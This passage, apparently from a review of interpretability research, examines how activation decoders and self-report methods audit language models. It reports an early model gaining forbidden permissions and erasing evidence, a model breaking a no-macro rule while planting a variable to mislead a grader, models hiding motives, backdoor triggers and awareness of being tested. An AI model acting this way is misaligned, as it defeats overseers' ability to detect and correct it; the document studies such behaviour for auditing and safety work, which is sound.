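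In earlier versions of the game, successful tools mostly led the auditor to the training documents. This helps little if nobody has the training data or if no particular document explains the behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, in some runs, use the NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

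Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

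The NLA also helped when agents could search all of the training data, but not when they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. An agent that searched that data for "reward model" usually found the Oxford study almost immediately.

NLAs mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already noticed to reward-model bias. This is useful because an agent could list 47 quirks without knowing what they have in common. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.

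The main reason to doubt this result is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the NLA from the model under audit, so the verbalizer began with whatever that model had learned about the Oxford study. It might have named the study because the activation represented it, or because something about recipes in the activation triggered what the verbalizer had already learned. They interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's hidden knowledge, but this role for the shared weights fits the self-report view at least as well. An NLA initialized from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate these explanations. Where the answer came from may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, because a copy of the suspect model would usually be available.

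The choice of layer also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific quirks but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, but the change probably favors NLAs over tools that find documents. Because the success rate was at most 15%, a failed audit would also be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

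### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the best-known example of information that a model seems to represent without saying, and researchers did not plant it. Developers test models in invented situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but the NLA descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

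To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. They used a language model to label whether each description referred to a test. Its labels matched theirs on 97% of the 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one of its 50 descriptions was labeled as referring to one.

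Under this rule, even a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would mistakenly count about 5% of transcripts as aware, if its errors were independent. The researchers therefore also scored transcripts from ordinary use. They flagged two of 50 coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations, and took this 4% as a rough noise level.

Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. According to Anthropic, the NLA's output showed signs of this awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behavior while coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations on Claude.ai was under 1%.

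Nobody can look up what a model really believes about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction under three manipulations:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. Awareness was generally higher on evaluations.
2. They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations they sampled, awareness rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.
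3. They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The first and third results could also arise if the NLA only recognized text that looks like a benchmark. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness named the question's format, such as "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science benchmark. A model can recognize a familiar type of question without treating the situation as a test of its behavior.

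Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. Positive steering shows only that the NLA can detect an idea researchers have added. Negative steering is more informative, because if it makes the NLA detect the idea less, that suggests some of the idea was already there. The critical paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the three manipulations show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but draws no stronger conclusion.

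Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and the threshold of one token in 50 is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The model's explicit remarks about being tested took up a small part of very long replies, so the random tokens often missed them. But even descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks did not mention a test. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

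A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterward whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work out the answer only when asked, using clues it had not put together while replying, and that it might not answer honestly. They suggest that a verbalizer has less room for new inferences because it receives only one activation. They acknowledge that linear probes might avoid both problems, and probes take much less compute to run.

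A model with known awareness would provide a more direct check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes such a model and a way to question it with an activation oracle. The researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then ask again with the options reversed, because an oracle may favor the option it read last. They compare the oracle's scores for the two words rather than relying on a single generated answer.

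### Audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs to examine new models before releasing them, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this use as common. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLAs described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as designed to look innocent. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

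In another case, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbalizer's descriptions called this a trick to mislead a grader. That is plausible, but a person reading the script might well reach the same conclusion, so the verbalizer could have inferred the motive from the same details.

In an audit of Opus 4.6, researchers had the model answer an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. As an independent check, they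 used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs also showed the model computing its answer early and relying on it more than on the tool's result. This supports the account of where the answer came from, but not the references to deception.

The strongest external evidence came from the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in other languages. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other foreign language. In the Russian example, the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the mention of vodka hadn't caused the switch.

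The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to infer the user's first language from small signs. They searched the training data and found such examples.

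## The case that decoders repeat the input or their own knowledge

When a decoder describes a user as a native Russian speaker, the target model may have represented that idea, or the decoder may have recovered the user's message from the activations and inferred it. Li and colleagues argue that common tests of decoders cannot distinguish these cases, and that decoders mostly failed a test that can. If they are right, an auditor who has the transcript might learn as much by giving it to an ordinary language model.

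By Li and colleagues' definition, privileged information also has to be out of reach of prompting. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a difference between two sets:

A_h(h) \ A_input(π)

A tool that reads a model's activations can only beat one that reads the transcript on accounts of the model that the activations support and the input does not. The secret word of a Taboo model meets this condition, but the subject of a news story does not, because the input already supports it.

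### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first tested Patchscopes and a LatentQA decoder on Llama 3.1 8B, using six kinds of factual question that earlier researchers had used to test these methods. For example, the target model reads a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the decoder has to name the country's currency. They also gave an ordinary copy of Llama the phrase and the question as text, with no activations.

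The LatentQA decoder and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. If the questions had required privileged information, a model without activations should have done worse.

This result is stronger evidence against the questions than against the decoders. The text-only model was a copy of the target and had the same knowledge of currencies, so a decoder that reported the target's knowledge perfectly would have scored about the same. The LatentQA decoder never received the phrase, so when it answered correctly, it had probably recovered "New Zealand" from the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that such questions can show whether a target model has discarded information about its input, but not whether it has added any.

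### Rebuilding the text from activations

The LatentQA decoder might have reached its score by text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activations and then answering from that text. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues performed the two steps separately. They trained a copy of Llama on a collection of 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama that received no activations.

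Texts rebuilt from every token's activations were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13, and the texts kept the structure of the original but changed the details. For example, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

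The table shows the share of correct answers on Llama. The last column uses text rebuilt from the activations of all tokens, the same activations the LatentQA decoder received.

| Question | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Original text | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
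| Sport an athlete plays | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The rebuilt text was as useful as the original. Answers based on it were at least as good as the LatentQA decoder's on four kinds of question and worse on the two about athletes. The decoder may have done better on those two because it found something beyond the text, but the 20-token limit on answers also favored a decoder trained to be brief.

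Text inversion is therefore enough to explain most of the LatentQA decoder's score, but the experiment doesn't show that the decoder works this way. The decoder wasn't trained to reproduce text, and Li and colleagues inverted activations from only two layers. There is more reason to suspect that activation oracles invert text, because their training includes predicting nearby text.

Zhao and colleagues later turned the same two steps into a decoder called AVPO. One model rebuilds the source text from a single activation without access to the question, and a second answers the question using only that text. To improve the first model, they sampled eight versions of each text and trained it to favor those that preserved names and numbers and allowed the second model to answer correctly. This training raised the score on short texts read by Llama 3.1 8B from 0.458 to 0.608, well above LatentQA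 and the activation oracle in the same comparison. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, did slightly better at rebuilding text from Llama's activations, so a decoder doesn't need to share the target's weights for this task.

The comparison probably favors AVPO, since the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training rewards, answered the questions and graded the results. In the best version, over a third of the rebuilt texts were highly repetitive. Still, an auditor can read the rebuilt text and see where an answer came from, which isn't possible with a question-answering decoder. The method adds little when the auditor already has the source text.

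### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the target model on facts that neither the input text nor the decoder contained. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The training text consisted of about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder had to use the target's activations to complete a prompt such as "The favorite food of x".

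The dataset has three versions:

- In the original version, the facts fit the stereotype that a name suggests. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the researchers reassigned the facts at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, they invented everything. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

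These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The text-only model had not learned about any of these people.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only model scored 15% even though it often ran out of tokens before answering, so names alone give away some of the answers in the original version. The LatentQA decoder's results on that version are therefore not enough to show that it read the target's new knowledge. On the shuffled version, Patchscopes scored substantially only on sports and board games, where repeated guessing without activations did nearly as well.

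In the shuffled version, the LatentQA decoder named the country that the target had learned for each person only 3% of the time. When Li and colleagues scored its answers against the original profiles, which this target had never seen, it was right about the country 94% of the time. The decoder had apparently recovered the name from the activations and supplied the stereotypical country itself.

The zero scores on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the facts, and it completed sentences about these people correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. But a fact stored in a model's weights need not be in its activations. The target had read only a name, and nothing in the text required it to recall the person's favourite sport, so it may not have done so. The decoder would also have had to produce "Zephyrball",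 a word it had never seen, from the activations.

### Giving the decoder the missing knowledge

To remove the problem of unknown words, Li and colleagues trained the decoder on facts about the fantasy world too. They extended the dataset to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. They trained the target on facts about all 200 people and the decoder on facts about 160, then tested the decoder on the other 40. The LatentQA decoder now averaged 24% accuracy and Patchscopes 35%. Random guessing among ten answers would score 10%.

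Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a decoder succeeds only when it shares the target's knowledge. The decoder may instead have learned which words could be answers, and then read a faint signal or guessed among them. A linear probe would normally help decide between these explanations by showing how much information the activation contains. Their probe averaged 25%, but it was weak because they trained it on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers per activation, and stopped after five iterations. The highest score any decoder could have reached is therefore unknown.

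Their next test avoids this difficulty because a decoder that reported only the target's knowledge should score zero. They kept the decoder, which had learned about the fantasy world, but replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not. The LatentQA decoder averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, about the same as when the target did know the facts. The decoder may have seen more of the names in this test, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the result shows that a decoder can present its own knowledge as the target's, and an auditor could not tell this from the answer.

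Another experiment, which used descriptions of people instead of answers to questions, supported the same conclusion. With an ordinary Llama as the decoder, Patchscopes produced the right facts 2% to 3% of the time in most of the first ten layers, whether or not the target had learned the shuffled profiles. When the decoder had also learned them, the rate was 19% to 35%.

In one partial exception, the target was given a list of someone's favourite things, ending with "Their name is", and a decoder trained on different profiles had to name the person. At the last layers, the decoder produced part of the right name up to 14% of the time, but never the full name. The target was about to output the first name anyway, so its own output would have revealed as much. Li and colleagues suggest using the logit lens in such cases.

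All of these experiments use models of about 8 billion parameters, and their only trained decoder learned from the LatentQA data, which is mostly about instructions in a prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and relied on question answering, and they leave open whether larger models would give more faithful descriptions.

### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether broader training would help. The PersonaQA data was not public, so they built their own version, with 100 invented people and 500 texts about each, under guidance from the original researchers. They used only the shuffled design because its answers are ordinary words that a decoder has already learned.

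On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full activation oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the full oracle reached 35%, but oracles with narrower training did about as well, so the variety of training data doesn't explain the higher score. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have stored the facts differently, or that the difference came from how they trained its oracles. For Haiku, they updated all of the oracle's weights instead of adding a small adapter, and took activations from a single middle layer.

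A score of 14% is low, but the highest achievable score may also be low. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions on the same facts, where guessing would score 50%. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. However, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the models whose activations they decoded, which suggests that the activations contained information the models had trouble using.

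This is some evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that decoders never recover privileged information. It isn't conclusive, because shuffling breaks the link between names and facts but doesn't change how common each answer is. A decoder that always named a popular sport would sometimes be right, and a trained oracle may be better than an untrained model at giving such direct answers. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with untrained decoders, but running an oracle without activations would have controlled better for guessing.

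Taboo models provide a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes running the same user message, in the same chat format, through three Taboo models built on each original model. The decoded answers differed with the model's secret word, whereas text inversion would have given the same answer for all three on the shared part of the text. The models' replies are weaker evidence because they contain different hints that a decoder could recover and interpret.

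### The same tokens after different problems

Researchers had deliberately planted these secrets, and ordinary models may be harder to read. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) therefore applied Karvonen and colleagues' released oracles to ordinary Qwen3 models in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They did the work in the MATS research program and later presented it in a conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

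Their most direct test for text inversion used 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They selected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote. They then gave the oracle the activations from each fragment and asked whether the model was missing information.

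| Problem the model had read | Source of the fragment | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning about the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 57% |

The oracle's answers followed the words of the fragment rather than the problem the model was working on. In the third row, the problem was still incomplete, but the researchers inserted the exact fragment from the complete version. The rate fell back to 57%, and the oracle gave the same answer as in the first row in 53 of 54 cases. Without the third row, the results would suggest that the oracle could partly detect the model's confusion. The oracle also never correctly identified the missing fact.

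The test shows what this oracle did with these activations, but it does not show that the activations contained the information. A neutral fragment may contain little information about a missing measurement, and Jakkli and colleagues do not report training a probe to check. Counting yes/no answers can also hide small changes in the oracle's probabilities, and Bauer and colleagues later found such changes informative in another test of the same oracles.

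In another test where the surrounding text doesn't state the answer, Qwen3-32B had to solve arithmetic problems without writing any reasoning. The oracle received activations from just before the answer and had to predict the number. It kept giving the same few numbers, usually 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. Jakkli and colleagues caution that they did not check whether the right number ranked highly among the oracle's other predictions. The oracles also did poorly at detecting sycophancy and at explaining why a model changed its line of reasoning.

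The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. Given activations from a fragment of a model's reasoning, the oracle predicted the tokens just before that fragment with a score of 45%, compared with 20% for a language model that read the same fragment as text. This is direct evidence of text inversion, since the oracle recovered text it had not been given.

Text inversion can't explain one positive result. Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered Qwen towards speaking like a pirate. Its reply was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read the reply detected no change. The oracle's output, however, mentioned the mysteries of the sea and an eagerness to explore. The oracle had recovered privileged information, but this kind may be unusually easy to read because steering adds the same vector throughout the text. Jakkli and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning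 may have a similar effect, which could help explain why oracles do well on models with planted secrets.

### Censored topics

The same group had previously found that Qwen3 models have learned facts about topics censored in China but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle that reported what these models were hiding would be very useful, and the models had not been built for a test. Jakkli and colleagues asked the target model about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs, then asked the oracle whether the model was hiding anything.

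The oracle could always tell a sensitive topic from a banal one, but anyone who read the prompt could do that too. The researchers therefore compared it with the same oracle without activations and with an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript. For each topic, the table shows how many of three answers detected censorship.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Qwen with the transcript |
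|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary copy of Qwen and the oracle each got five of nine answers right, and the ordinary copy gave more detail on two of the topics. The oracle got seven right without activations. Nine answers are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign here that activations helped.

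The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already contains the censored facts, and a question about organ harvesting, for example, reveals the subject. Jakkli and colleagues think that training it to answer questions about hidden instructions and model behavior may also have weakened its censorship. An auditor might still learn true facts from such an oracle, but any less censored copy of Qwen could provide them, and they would not show what the target model was representing when it refused to answer.

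### Tests that control for text inversion

The conference version of this work recommends that future evaluations of oracles include a run without activations and tasks where text inversion can't help. If an oracle does just as well without activations, it may be answering from its own knowledge or from clues in the question. A text-only model shows how much an ordinary reader could get from the transcript. In the censorship test, either control would have been enough to cast doubt on the oracle's correct answers.

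Another approach is to choose questions that the text does not answer. Bauer and colleagues aimed to do this in both their training questions and AObench. In the conference version of their paper, they name two requirements for training data: targetedness (text inversion shouldn't reach the answer) and solvability (the activations should plausibly contain it).

*WorkspaceBench* takes a similar approach on a larger scale. Its 3,356 questions, in 27 families, are about intermediate variables, the values a model computes on the way to its output. If a value appears in neither the input nor the output, a decoder can't copy it, but a capable decoder might still recover the problem and solve it itself.

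Li and colleagues propose a way to detect this kind of recomputation. Researchers would collect inputs that the target and the decoder answer differently when run separately. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. If the two models already agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them produced it. Researchers could also use facts from after the decoder's training cutoff, without having to plant knowledge in the target.

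Bazzani and Mossing tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, choosing from nine languages. They gave it either the essay or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in the essay, and asked the question in 32 different wordings. They ran the same comparison for the other attributes in this group of tests. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the original text.

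This result is hard to explain if the descriptions only repeated the input, because a partial copy should be less useful than the whole essay. The essay may still have contained the information, though. The target model computed its activations from the essay, so anything they contain about the writer must come from the essay and from what the model learned in training. A stronger reader, or a classifier trained on many such essays, might also identify the writer's language. The information was privileged only in the sense that Qwen3-8B represented it but could not reliably report it when asked.

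## The case that decoding gives self-report a new route

The verbalizer that helped Qwen3-8B identify an essay writer's native language was a trained copy of that model, and most other trained decoders also start from the weights of the model they decode. Giving an activation to such a copy may therefore amount to asking the model about itself, with a vector replacing some of the text. On this view, a decoded description is a self-report obtained by a new route, and it can contain only what the model can put into words.

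Two research groups support different parts of this view. Barez and colleagues note that copies of the target usually make better decoders than other models do, and infer that fine-tuning draws out an ability the target already has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think that models have a latent ability to describe their own activations, but worry that some information may be impossible to verbalize. Neither group concludes that decoding is only self-report.

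*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* proposes the privileged-access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. This hypothesis could be false even if activations contain privileged information (facts that the input text doesn't give), because another model might read that information as well as the target model can.

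Barez and colleagues trace the hope of self-explaining machines to MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. Systems like it followed explicit rules, so they could display the rule they had applied. A language model has no explicit list of rules to display, so it would have to learn to describe its own computation.

### Naming an injected concept

If decoding draws on an existing ability, models that haven't been trained to decode activations should show some of it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey tested this with steering. In one trial, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. The model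 reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They mentioned an injection before their writing had changed in any way that could reveal the concept, so they can't have inferred it from their own words. But Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and may invent other details, such as how intense the pattern feels.

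Another experiment suggests that models sometimes check their earlier activations without being told to. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

Lindsey counts a description as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

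- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the internal state it describes.
- That dependence is internal, so the model isn't inferring the state from its own output.
- The model registers the state as its own before reporting it. A vector that simply pushes the model to write "love" doesn't count.

A decoder doesn't need to meet the last condition. An activation oracle that receives a vector for "love" and writes "love" has only translated the vector. Decoding therefore requires less of a model than introspection does, and could succeed where ordinary self-reports fail.

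Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its activations, and these signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

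The model also became better at naming the concept. The mutual information between the nine injected concepts and the model's answers, which measures how much the answers reveal about the concepts, rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If all nine concepts were equally common, perfect answers would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model was often wrong but not answering at random. A decoder that reads a middle layer would receive the signal before it weakens.

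### Explaining a model's own features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* most directly tests the privileged-access hypothesis. The researchers trained several models to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a feature's vector as if it were a word in the prompt and had to describe the text that activates the feature.

To score a description, another model uses it to predict how strongly the vector will respond to each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, multiplied by 100. The researchers trained the models only on features but also tested them on whole activations and on differences between two activations.

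| Model writing the descriptions | New features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapping starts random | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapping fitted first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (SelfIE) | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

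Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations much better than Qwen3-8B or the larger Llama 3.1 70B did. It also learned faster, reaching 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training data, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

However, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well as the target, and it can't have done so by knowing about itself. The researchers suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are, and the results for the 70B model support this. Its vectors have more dimensions, so it needs a learned mapping to read the smaller model's activations. When the researchers fitted that mapping to align the two models' activations before the main training, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Even the untrained target beat the trained Qwen on whole activations, although the target's score is the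 best of five attempts at different vector strengths.

A copy of the target may therefore make a good decoder mainly because it stores concepts along the same directions. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has self-knowledge, and it allows that other models could learn to decode the target too. For example, Zhao and colleagues' small Qwen decoder rebuilt text from Llama's activations slightly better than a Llama decoder did.

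The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how two kinds of change would affect Qwen3-8B's output. In one test, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a different sentence. In the other, they removed a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question. A prediction counted as correct only if it got both parts right: whether the output changed and what the new output was.

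| Model making the prediction | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint changed the target's answer in about half of the questions, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training improved the predictions a lot, and it helped Qwen more than Llama. But a copy of Qwen has an advantage in the hint test, because it can work out how it would answer without the hint. It may be simulating the target instead of inspecting how the target reached its answer. The researchers also point out that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because they trained the explaining copy and left the target unchanged.

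Models do not show privileged access in every test. Barez and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models'. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Describing fine-tuning without activations

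A model can also learn to describe itself without receiving activations as input. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model. Each copy learned to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter to make 4,660 of these copies name their topics when asked.

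On 100 copies with new topics, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it for how closely its answers matched the true topic. The question was the same for every copy and didn't include the code, so text inversion can't explain the result. The information had to come from the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works on the weights directly or learns to interpret the activations they produce. If it interprets activations, it would do much the same job as a decoder, but inside the target model.

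The adapter for hidden topics did not generalize well to summarizing news stories that a model had learned. It scored only 1.25, while a second adapter trained for that task scored 4.22.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and much more varied behaviors. They trained their main adapter on six categories of fine-tuned model, with about 100 models in each. Some models downplayed fire safety risks, for instance, and others always chose the cheapest home. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over plausible but false ones.

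They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were also trained not to confess to them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time. The next-best method reached 53%, and the best method that reads a model's internals reached 44%. The comparison included activation oracles, so on this benchmark trained self-report identified hidden behaviors more often than decoding did.

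Very little training was enough to produce some of these reports. On Qwen3-14B, adding one learned vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A minimal adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out knowledge the model already holds in an accessible form, but they don't claim this is introspection in the strict sense.

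The adapter also often makes a model report one of the behaviors used in training when it has none of them. It is less effective on behaviors that the original model already had. Models reported two AuditBench behaviors 22% and 26% of the time when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter's training, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the original model already had them.

Trained self-report and decoding don't always reveal the same things. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a Llama version of the model from the auditing game. With the adapter, its answers acknowledged 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, up from 2 without it, but never included the motive behind them. Agents with an NLA sometimes found that motive in the Haiku version, although the NLA didn't help them find more of the individual quirks. The two tests used different models and procedures, so they don't show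 which method is better. Still, such opposite strengths would be surprising if decoding were just self-report with a different input.

### Information a decoder may be unable to express

A decoder that depends on what its underlying model can put into words will miss anything the model represents but cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. The model must detect the trigger to act on it, and tools that analyze its internal mechanisms may find the trigger too. But the model might not be able to state the trigger, and the researchers are unsure whether an NLA could.

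They add that this doesn't seem to have limited their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because readers can't tell from a description what it has left out. NLA training offers only limited protection against such omissions, since the verbalizer gets little reward for describing a trigger that accounts for a tiny part of the activation.

Goel and colleagues found evidence for this limit in trained self-report. They used the same fine-tuned models but trained the adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, so the adapter showed no sign that it had learned anything about the codes.

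This comes close to the earlier test for separating rules a model cannot state from rules it merely does not state. Even after training on thousands of correct reports, the models failed on new cases. Goel and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the direction of the computation. A program can check whether a password matches a stored code without containing the password in readable form, and recovering the password from the program may be very hard. Reporting the topic is easier because the model only has to produce something it has learned to write. They call this explanation partly speculative, and more training or a different adapter might still succeed.

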